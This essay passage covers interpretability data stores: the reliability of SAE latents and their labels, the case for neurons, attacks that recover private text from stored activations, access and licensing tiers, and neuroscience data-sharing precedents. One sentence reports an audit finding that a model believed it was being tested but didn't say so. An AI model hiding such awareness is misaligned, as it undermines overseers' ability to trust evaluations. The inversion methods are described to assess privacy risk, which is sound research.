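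These results don't necessarily contradict those of Paulo and Belrose. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search, and they chose the sparsity carefully. They also started from small dictionaries, which should contain mostly common latents. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the number in the largest dictionary. More of the largest dictionary may be stable, but this comparison covers only latents the small one already had. Results also depend on how stability is measured. Nelson and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found TopK dictionaries fairly stable when they compared only directions and not encodings.

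The common latents are therefore probably much safer to cite than the rare ones. A store could hold dictionaries trained with several seeds and record how many of them contain each latent. But a latent that keeps reappearing may still have the wrong label, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

### How a label gets its score

Most automatic labels still come from the procedure that OpenAI introduced for neurons. One language model, the explainer, writes the label, and a second, the judge, uses it to predict which of some new passages activate the latent. The label's score depends heavily on which passages are used. Suppose a latent fires only on shipping contracts and the explainer labels it "legal text". If the judge gets ten shipping contracts and ten random non-legal passages, it predicts that the latent will fire only on the contracts, and the label scores 100%. If divorce papers and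 patents replace the random passages, the judge predicts that the latent will fire on all twenty, and the same label scores 50%, which is chance level.

Labels for rare latents are difficult to test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, a judge that always predicts "no" would be right every time, whatever the label was.

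Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a label by strength. They consider it weak if only the selected examples support the label, and moderate if the label predicts activations on unseen text. Stronger evidence requires the label to hold up against counterexamples and distinguish the latent from similar ones. They cite Ma and colleagues (2025), who use counterexamples to revise labels, and McCann (2026), who checks whether one label fits unrelated latents equally well.

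A good score may not depend on anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for chance. SAEs and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of a network with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who found that trained and random models had similar average scores in several settings. An average score therefore means little unless it is compared with a random network's score. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every explanation as an estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against alternatives.

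### Labels that fit the examples but not the latent

Researchers knew about this problem before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Shone and Dunlap cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2021 studied neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often shared an obvious theme, but the theme seemed to change when the researchers took sentences from a different text collection. A label written from one collection may therefore describe that collection as much as the neuron.

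Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for a different fault. Even if every passage in a latent's record is about watermelons, the latent may fail to activate on many other passages about watermelons. They call the share of similar texts that activate a latent its sensitivity. To measure it, they showed a language model 15 passages that activated the latent, had it write ten similar ones, and ran those through the SAE and the model the SAE was trained on. They left out the latent's label because including it in early trials made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because labels were sometimes too general.

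The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new, similar texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

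One known reason a latent misses texts that fit its label is absorption. A latent for mathematics may not fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific latent for algebra fires instead, which keeps the number of active latents low. Someone who used the mathematics latent to count mathematical texts would miss those passages. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven types of SAE they compared. A better explainer can't make the latent fire on the missed passages. At best, it can write a label that mentions the exception.

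Research on image models suggests that larger dictionaries have a similar drawback. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) started from pictures in which people had marked attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. They found the group of latents that best matched each attribute, then tested those latents on pairs of synthetic images that differed only in that attribute. If the latents represented stripes, they should switch on when the stripes appeared and off when they disappeared. Larger dictionaries matched the human annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so medium-sized ones did best overall. Of all the measures the researchers tried, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

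A label can also correctly describe when a latent fires but omit what the latent does, as with the "download" latent in the first section. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) estimates how common this might be. Liu and Deng used only the weights to calculate which output tokens each latent favors, then checked whether those tokens were related. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B favors "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". By their criteria, 24% of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B favored related tokens. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples, though a language model largely agreed with their classification.

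Switching off some of these latents changed the score of each one's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of the same strength. Some of the remaining three-quarters may still be useful, for example by directing the attention heads of the next layer, which a label about text wouldn't describe.

### What error rate should a user expect?

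Nobody has measured one error rate for all stored labels, and the answer depends on how people use them. The figures from Tian and colleagues give a rough range for the simplest use, predicting which texts activate a latent:

| Group | Latents | Share of the group that is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Label scores at least 0.9 | 1,347 | 6% (82 with sensitivity of 0.5 or less) |
| All latents they could test | 2,061 | up to 39% (those 82, plus 714 with lower-scoring labels) |
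| Latents they excluded | 7,939 | unknown |

The 39% is probably too high, because some low scores came from noise in the scoring and the latents looked fine on inspection. The 6% is probably too low for a typical label, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the original 10,000 latents and favored simple ones.

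Users should therefore expect at least one in sixteen high-scoring labels of common latents to be seriously misleading. If they ignore the scores, the rate might be one in four or worse. A rare latent's label is best treated as a search hint. Users who want to know how a latent affects the output need a separate test, since labels usually aren't written to describe that effect.

Label errors may also be more common in the latents where they do the most harm. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents that contribute most to the total activation were harder to interpret than the rest and more often near-duplicates of each other. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some SAEs for over 30%. A bad label on one of these ten would barely change an average over thousands of latents, but it would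 appear in a large share of analyses.

### Laboratories change direction

A store also has to remain useful when research priorities change. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary probes at recognizing harmful requests, and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe.

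Anthropic's team has done much the same. Its long-term goal had been to break models down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that over the past year the team has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers need monitors that read activations. That makes activations more important, but a monitor for one kind of misbehavior doesn't need a catalog of everything in the model.

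The tools have changed as well. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. SAE research has continued too, and in June Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. New variants are almost as much of a problem for a repository as researchers abandoning SAEs would be, because each one makes the existing dictionaries look dated.

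### The 2026 case for neurons

The most direct challenge to dictionaries came from researchers who think they were never necessary. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. He had helped produce some of that evidence, including a well-known example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now blames most such cases on weak tools and on flaws in the design of early networks. He also argues that many apparently unrelated responses grew out of each other during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

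Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can respond to different things. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

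Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert MLPs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero for each token, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also tested their written descriptions of neurons by switching a neuron off and replacing its strong activations with values that a language model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Using the same descriptions, a model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

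Other groups reached similar conclusions with different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behavior, and found that MLP neurons described them as sparsely as SAEs did. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

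### Objections to the neuron results

The measurement of sparsity by Tigges and colleagues came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated it on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but they have so many more that the number still rose:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
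|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also notes that the original test left one part of the MLPs untouched, an expert that processes every token. With that part included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. This doesn't refute the claim that each neuron is understandable. But an explanation of one token that involves 286,000 neurons is of little use to a person, even if every neuron has a perfect label. A dictionary might represent the same token at one layer with about a hundred latents, though it leaves something out.

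A second objection is that the texts used to study neurons may be too ordinary. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. Neurons that look simple on ordinary text may not look simple in those situations, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar change when they switched text collections.

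Some researchers still consider neurons the wrong unit. Zhang and Wang hold that superposition makes each neuron mix many unrelated concepts, which Cammarata disputes. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explained the activations of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, better than neurons did. AlexNet is even older than the networks whose design Cammarata blames, so this is weak evidence about current language models. The labeling study that inneratom-ai plans to run to test the 90% figure would be more informative.

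### What would outlast a dictionary?

Neurons have one clear advantage as reference data, whoever is right about their meaning. They are part of the model, so neuron 271 in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B is the same for everyone who downloads the same weights, with no seed or dictionary size to agree on. Two groups can label it ten years apart and know they are describing the same neuron. The labels can still be wrong in the ways described above, but people can correct them without changing what they refer to.

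Recorded activations last in the same sense. If a better kind of dictionary appears, researchers can train it on residual stream activations saved for an older kind. Neuron activations are less practical to save in bulk. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. At six bytes for each neuron's position and value, that would take up 1.7 megabytes per token, or 1.7 terabytes for a million tokens.

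Features and labels are tied to one model, and by the time outsiders have studied and labeled its parts, its developer has usually replaced it. Google released Gemma 3 about nine months after Gemma 2, and the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries followed another nine months later. Neurons in the old model have no official counterparts in the new one.

However, researchers keep using old models much longer than the public does. Liu and Deng's 2026 paper is about Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and Zhang and Wang still include GPT-2 small, from 2019. For studying basic questions about how networks work, or for testing a new method, a well-documented old model can be more useful than an undocumented new one. A repository of data on old models would be much less useful to someone deciding whether a newly released model is safe.

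### Finding errors in what others have shared

Researchers found most of the faults described here because someone had shared the faulty objects. For example, Karvonen and colleagues introduced SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, in 2025 and released a large collection of SAEs of different types and sizes with it. Its eight measures cover reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and how well an SAE separates different concepts. Tian and colleagues used these SAEs to show that sensitivity, which the eight measures didn't cover, falls as SAEs get larger. Zhang and Wang used them, along with two other public collections, to find the problem with dominant latents.

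When two groups measure the same files, differences in training can't explain why their results disagree. Zhang and Wang have in turn published their code and newly trained SAEs, so others can look for faults in their results. An SAE can serve this purpose without being right, as long as it stays available and unchanged and has a clear record of its origin.

Replacing faulty labels costs little. Suppose the explainer model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 20 for each latent. At GPT-4o mini's launch prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, new labels for 16,384 latents would cost less than $3. Labels for 60 million latents, about what Neuronpedia held in 2025, would cost roughly $10,000. Testing the labels against difficult counterexamples would cost more, because someone would have to find or write the counterexamples and run the original model on them.

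Relabeling works only if the store has kept the examples, and those examples limit how good the new labels can be. If a record contains only the strongest activations from one text collection, even an excellent explainer will miss what the latent does elsewhere. Saving passages from a second collection and a random sample of weaker activations would probably improve future labels more than waiting for a better explainer.

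## Who should be able to see what?

Storing more examples would improve future labels, but every example is text whose writer may not want it in a public database. Activations can also expose text, even when the file contains none of it. Other objects can reveal a company's secrets or come with license terms that users overlook. A single access rule for the whole repository would therefore be too strict for some objects and too loose for others.

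### Recovering text from activations

As Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the activation that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for the last token of prompt $s$. For another prompt $s'$, the squared distance between the two activations is

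$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2$$

This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a strict form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. They also proved that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into that set. They compared 100,000 real prompts, or about five billion pairs, in six models and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation in any model.

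Their algorithm, SipIt, uses this to recover the text. It needs the model's weights and the activations of every token at one layer. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so SipIt can work out the tokens one at a time. Suppose a model knows three words and its activations have two numbers:

| Position | Recorded | If "cat" | If "dog" | If "sat" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
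| 1 | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.4) | dog |
| 2, after "dog" | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.8) | sat |

Errors in the recording don't matter if they are less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Here "dog" and "sat" at position 1 are the closest, 0.36 apart, so SipIt tolerates any error below 0.18. Rounding the numbers to save disk space would therefore rarely protect the text.

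SipIt needs at most about a million trials to recover 20 tokens of GPT-2 text, and usually far fewer because it tries the most likely candidates first. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on 100 20-token prompts and recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, taking about nine minutes each.

Other groups have recovered longer and more sensitive text. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded activations after the fifth layer of ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models, then adjusted an artificial input until it produced the same activations. On medical consultations averaging 112 tokens, they recovered at least 92% of the tokens for every model and over 98% for every Qwen model. Deeper layers are harder to invert but not safe. Before SipIt appeared, Dong, Meng and colleagues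 (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, had recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model.

The results depend on the text and on whether one counts tokens or whole passages. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) used activations from the middle of GPT-2 to recover 94.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages, but they recovered only 13.7% of the passages without error. A simpler attack recovered every token of artificial clinical notes written from templates, but only 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that long texts and very coarse rounding bring some activations close enough together to make recovery harder in practice.

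A few wrong tokens in the recovered text may not protect anyone, though. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) found that their errors on ten-token prompts were mostly common function words, while they recovered content words almost perfectly. They could also tell where a reconstruction had gone wrong without seeing the original, because the mismatch jumped at the first wrong token.

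### Can a store protect the text?

Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection to the text behind its activations. According to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), inversion attacks require the weights of the layers before the recorded point. But Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model to translate activations into text without using the weights. It scored 81.6 out of 100 on matching tokens for prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Training it required activations paired with the text that produced them, and a store could supply these pairs by accident. If a company released recordings of a secret model on public text with token IDs, and on private text without them, an attacker could train a translator on the public recordings and use it to decode the private ones.

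Adding random noise isn't a good solution either. Fan and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop their attack also ruined the model's answers. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 ways of adding noise to a single activation, and none gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness.

A store might instead keep only the list of latents that are active on each token. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) found in experiments on image models that most of the measured leakage, including leakage of people's identities, came from which units were active, and the units' values added little. Those experiments didn't use SAEs, but a list of active latents is the same kind of data, so it would be unwise to assume the list is anonymous.

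Keeping only a few activations per document would defeat SipIt, but anyone who suspects that a particular text is in the store could still run it through the model and compare the activations. A few activations can also reveal things about the writer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the experiment on essayists' native languages used descriptions of only four to eight randomly chosen activations per text.

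### Activations of public and private text

The risk comes from text that the store's owner wouldn't publish. When a store publishes the text along with the activations, as it could with GPT-2's activations on OpenWebText, the activations expose nothing that the text hasn't already.

That applies to Gemma Scope. Google hasn't released the text behind its 20 pebibytes of activations, but anyone can download the Gemma weights, so releasing the activations would in effect release the text. Fan and colleagues' method took about seven minutes on a gaming graphics card to recover an average prompt of 36 tokens. At that speed, one card would need about 3,000 years to recover all 8 billion tokens. But it could recover a single medical question in perhaps half an hour, so the time needed to recover the whole collection wouldn't protect the person who asked that question.

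Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores activations is handling the user's exact words and should follow the data-protection rules that apply to the text itself. Regulators have not settled this. In 2024 the data protection commissioner in Hamburg argued that a model's weights aren't personal data, but that opinion concerned traces of training data and didn't cover activations recorded while people use a model. Nikolaou and colleagues' conclusion seems right for complete recordings of a conversation's activations. If a user asks a company to delete a conversation, deleting the text but keeping the activations would leave a copy that others can read.

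### Examples that republish text

Feature records contain excerpts of text, so they expose it without any attack. At the earlier estimate of fifty examples per latent, the records for a dictionary of 16,384 latents hold about 800,000 excerpts. The text behind such a dictionary on Neuronpedia has 4.7 million tokens, or about 37,000 passages of 128 tokens. Each passage could therefore appear more than twenty times on average, and the records might reproduce much of the collection. They also sort the text by topic, so a latent that responds to phone numbers would have a page full of phone numbers.

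The dictionary is less of a problem, since the attacks described above all start from activations. Labels usually expose little, although a label can repeat a name from the examples.

Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B on chat data from LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, the dataset contains a million real conversations from 210,000 IP addresses. LMSYS has removed some personal details and is still working to improve the redaction. Researchers must fill in a form to request the raw conversations. Neuronpedia lists 10,000 prompts from this dataset as the source for its public pages on the SAE. The page for one latent, labeled "safety and well-being", shows no examples, but a page with the usual examples would show excerpts from conversations to people who never accepted the dataset's license agreement.

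OpenAI avoided the problem by using different text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* illustrates latents with documents that activate them. As Willison (2024) noticed, the public viewer offered only 65,536 latents and showed their activations on the "uncopyrighted" version of the Pile, not on OpenAI's internal training data. That version leaves out five parts of the Pile, including two collections of books and two of subtitles, but it still contains ordinary web pages, most of which are also under copyright. Showing short excerpts for research may well be lawful, but that depends on the country, and no license settles it.

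Replacing the text also makes latents harder to interpret. Willison found one that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. The connection might be clearer in GPT-4's training text, or there might be no connection.

A store could also publish references instead of excerpts. Each reference would give the collection, document and token position, and the reader's program would fetch the passage from the collection's owner. If the owner removed a document, it would disappear from the feature records too. Feature pages would load more slowly and would lose their examples if the collection went offline.

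### What companies withhold

Anthropic published some details of its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and withheld others. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the model's middle layer. They published the training method, examples of text that activates the latents, and unflattering statistics, such as that about 65% of the largest SAE's latents never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. They withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer in place of the real one. They explain that the model is proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons.

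Anthropic didn't release the dictionaries. A dictionary would reveal at least the model's width, because each latent is a direction with as many numbers as the activation. Knowing the width helps in estimating the number of parameters. Outsiders would have gained little from the files anyway, because they couldn't obtain Claude's activations for new text. OpenAI similarly released code and dictionaries for open models but only a viewer for GPT-4.

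Raw activations would disclose the most information. They also reveal the model's width and possibly the input text, and a competitor with enough of them could train a model to imitate the original. A company willing to publish examples and labels may therefore have good reasons to withhold activations.

### When the dictionary and the model have different licenses

Gemma Scope's Creative Commons license, CC-BY, lets people copy, change and sell the dictionaries as long as they give credit. Gemma 2's custom terms forbid certain uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to pass the restrictions on. People can study a dictionary's directions under CC-BY alone, but they need Gemma 2 to apply the dictionary to a new sentence, so the custom terms then apply too.

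It is less clear how outsiders can license dictionaries they train on Gemma. Google's terms extend to "model derivatives", which include works based on Gemma and models trained on its intermediate data to perform similarly. An SAE doesn't perform like Gemma, so it probably falls outside the second category. A transcoder is a closer case because it imitates part of the model. If either counts as a derivative, its maker can't simply publish it under CC-BY, although Google can do so with its own.

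Goodfire took a simpler approach and says that anyone who uses its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B agrees to Meta's license for the model. This avoids a conflict but applies Meta's conditions to people who never run Llama. A store should list the licenses of the dictionary, the model and the example text separately, since a user may need all three.

### Levels of access

Some people worry that detailed knowledge of a model's internals could help someone misuse it. The usual reply is that open weights already let anyone change the model as they like, so a feature dictionary for an open model adds little risk.

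Goodfire was more careful. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company removed about 3.5% of the latents from that model's SAE and 30% from the one for Llama 3.1 8B, counting dead latents. Most of the harmful latents related to graphic descriptions of crimes in the chat data. Safety researchers could ask for the complete SAEs. McGrath and colleagues also thought releasing SAEs added little risk, but their reason was that the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. This argument gets weaker as open models improve, so they planned further safety tests.

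Open download is the cheapest option and the easiest to build on, but the owner can't take back a file once someone has downloaded it. With registration, the owner knows who has a copy and can tell them about a correction or a deletion request. Under a data-use agreement, users also make promises, such as not to identify anyone or pass the files on. The agreement works only if users keep their promises or the owner can enforce them, so owners often want a university to sign as well.

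Remote queries keep the files on the owner's computers. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), NDIF's David Bau argues for this kind of "structured access" to models. He says that closed models prevent independent scrutiny, while an open model can't be recalled once it causes harm. With a service like NDIF, outsiders could study a model's internals without holding its weights. A neutral host could run the service if companies didn't trust each other.

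Bau also suggests limiting downloads so that stealing the weights would take months or years. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copying it at 1 gigabyte a day would take five and a half years. But a gigabyte could hold one layer's activations from Llama 3.3 70B for about 61,000 tokens, so a limit that protects the weights could still expose many private conversations. To protect those, the service would have to return only summaries, such as a probe's accuracy.

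The most restrictive option is a private copy of the store's software. Lin made this possible for Neuronpedia, so a hospital or company could load its own dictionaries and examples without showing them to anyone. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) allows the public site to save the activations from some searches to load results faster. Other visitors can't browse these activations unless the user shares the link, and Neuronpedia leaves email and IP addresses out of its data exports. Still, a private copy is the better choice for confidential text.

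### What privacy rules do for brain data

Neuroscientists have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A brain scan usually includes the outline of the face, even after researchers remove the participant's name. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz and colleagues photographed 84 volunteers and used commercial software to compare the photographs with faces reconstructed from their scans. The software ranked the correct scan first for 70 of them (83%).

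Researchers can erase the face from a brain scan before sharing it, but this doesn't always prevent identification. In a 2021 study of 157 volunteers, Schwarz and colleagues found that software still matched 28% to 38% of scans after popular tools had removed the faces. The tools also slightly changed automatic measurements of the brain. Adding noise to activations involves the same kind of trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but so far a worse one, since a scan without a face is still useful for most brain research.

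Open Brain Consent, a project by neuroscientists, provides consent forms in many languages that ask participants for permission to share their data and explain that some risk of identification remains. A version for European law comes with an agreement for data users. A company that wants to share activations from real conversations could ask its users for permission in a similar way. It can't do this for old web text, whose authors mostly don't know that it is in a training set.

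The Human Connectome Project, which scanned about 1,200 young adults, sets different access rules for different parts of the same person's data. Researchers can download the scans after registering and accepting terms that forbid them to identify anyone. Exact ages and family relationships require a separate application, because many participants are twins or siblings and a relative could recognize them. Most users never need the restricted data, but people who study heredity have to apply, and they can't publish restricted details about individuals.

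UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million people, is stricter. Researchers must describe a health-related project, wait for approval and pay a fee that depends on the tier of data they want. It has also moved users towards analyzing data on its own cloud platform instead of downloading it. This gives it more control over copies, but researchers have to pay for computing there and can't always use their own tools. These requirements would deter most people who only want to look up what a latent in GPT-2 responds to.

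### Which object belongs at which level?

The Connectome Project's approach suits interpretability best, because most of the material is harmless and a small part isn't:

| Object | Main risk | Reasonable access |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of an open model on public text | little beyond the text itself | open download |
| Activations on unpublished text or conversations | recovery of the text | remote queries that return summaries, or a private copy |
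| Activations of a closed model | company secrets, possibly text | remote queries |
| Dictionary for an open model | conflicting licenses | open download |
| Dictionary for a closed model | the model's width | remote queries |
| Feature records from public text | copyright, personal details | open download, with references where the license forbids copies |
| Feature records from conversations | personal details | data-use agreement, or new examples from public text |
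| Labels | an occasional name | open download after a check |

English descriptions from natural language autoencoders need the same protection as the text behind the activations, even though they look like labels.

People disagree most about the activations of conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues would treat them exactly like the conversations themselves. Politis and Pappas would want to know who the attacker is, what the text is and how success is measured before calling any arrangement private or unsafe. Even so, their own results suggest caution. Against one defense they tested, attackers recovered no more than 1.5% of passages in full but still recovered 48% to 66% of the names.

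People agree even less about closed models. Bau thinks companies would benefit from outside research if a service could protect their weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far published selected results about their models' latents, so outsiders can read the examples the companies chose but can't test a latent on their own sentences.

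## How did neuroscience get laboratories to adopt shared formats?

Access rules and records of origin help only if laboratories deposit their data and describe it the same way. Neuroscientists have worked on this since about 2000. Their first large archive of brain scans relied on a journal's rule to bring in data, and it stopped taking new data after seven years. Two later formats, one for brain scans and one for recordings from neurons, spread much further.

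### The fMRI Data Center

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of the brain are active by measuring changes in blood oxygen. The scanner takes an image of the brain about every two seconds, and a study produces gigabytes of images, but the published paper usually has only a few pictures and a table. In 2000, neuroscientists at Dartmouth College opened the fMRI Data Center to collect the complete data. They had a grant of $4.7 million over five years, according to the National Science Foundation's *Brain image database benefits research and education worldwide* (2001).

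Michael Gazzaniga, the center's director, also edited the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. He announced that the journal would require authors to send the data from their fMRI studies to the center, and he urged other editors to do the same. About 50 researchers signed a letter of protest, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *fMRI center's push to share data has neuroimagers on edge*. They argued that authors have a right to publish further findings from their own data and that someone else might now publish those findings first. The center let authors delay the release of their images for a fixed period, which only partly met this concern. Gazzaniga and Rockmore (2001), in *Data Are Most Useful When Openly Shared*, conceded that researchers naturally feel almost as if they own their data, because careers depend on publications.

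Ravi Menon, who ran an fMRI laboratory in Canada, had a different objection. Unlike a gene sequence, an fMRI result depends on the scanner, the task and the processing, so the images mean little without a detailed description of all three. Dictionaries need a detailed description for the same reason.

The center responded to this problem by asking for raw, partly processed and final images, plus details of the participants, the scanner and the task. Poldrack, Barch and colleagues call this a "completist" philosophy in *Toward open sharing of task-based fMRI data* (2013) and say that depositors often complained about it. In a talk, Chris Gorgolewski, who later led the development of a simpler format, described the preparation as "a week, a very frustrating week". The files were also too large for the internet of the time, so authors sent the larger datasets on discs or tapes, and anyone who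 requested a study received 15 or more CDs or DVDs, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Dartmouth center collects functional MRI data* (2003).

The editors of two other journals, *Neuroreport* and *Neuroscience*, declined to require deposits. Poldrack and colleagues recall an announcement that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* would require them, but in April 2003 the journal only encouraged them. Charles Jennings, the editor of *Nature Neuroscience*, thought the project needed efficient infrastructure and broad agreement that the benefits outweighed the risks, and he thought it had neither.

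In April 2003 the center held just over 50 studies and was receiving about one more each week. At that pace it would have had about 240 by the end of 2006, but it ended up with 107. *Improving functional magnetic resonance imaging reproducibility* notes that it has accepted no new data since 2007. Poldrack and colleagues attribute this to a lack of further funding, so the center's end doesn't prove that journal rules can't work, and journals in genetics and crystallography already had them. But one journal's rule covered only a small part of the field, and authors who disliked it could publish elsewhere.

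In their 2013 paper *Why share data?*, Van Horn and Gazzaniga wrote that the hostile reaction had caught them "somewhat off guard". In *The Perils of Sharing Brain Scans*, the blogger Neuroskeptic quotes them wondering whether they had started too early.

### A folder of files with fixed names

Poldrack's group then built an archive called OpenfMRI, which required only the information that a standard analysis needs. Its staff still had to work with depositors to convert each dataset, because no one had formally written down the format. The only way to check a conversion was to run the analysis and see whether it finished. By March 2015 the archive had 33 full datasets.

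Poldrack, Markiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *The past, present, and future of the brain imaging data structure (BIDS)* that an archive could last only if depositors did this work themselves and a program checked it. The group began planning a new archive, OpenNeuro, with money from a private foundation. In January 2015, researchers met at Stanford and began designing the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), the format OpenNeuro would use.

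An earlier format called XCEDE had described each dataset in XML, a markup language that many scientists find hard to write. It let people arrange their files in any way and store images in any format, so programs had to read the description first and then perhaps convert the images. Few laboratories adopted it. BIDS puts the most important information in the names of folders and files. Gorgolewski, Auer and colleagues (2016), in *The brain imaging data structure*, demonstrate it on a study of 29 people who performed four tasks. This is part of the result:

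```
dataset_description.json
participants.tsv
task-stopsignal_bold.json
sub-01/
  anat/
    sub-01_T1w.nii.gz
  dwi/
    sub-01_dwi.nii.gz
  func/
    sub-01_task-stopsignal_bold.nii.gz
    sub-01_task-stopsignal_events.tsv
sub-02/
  ...
```

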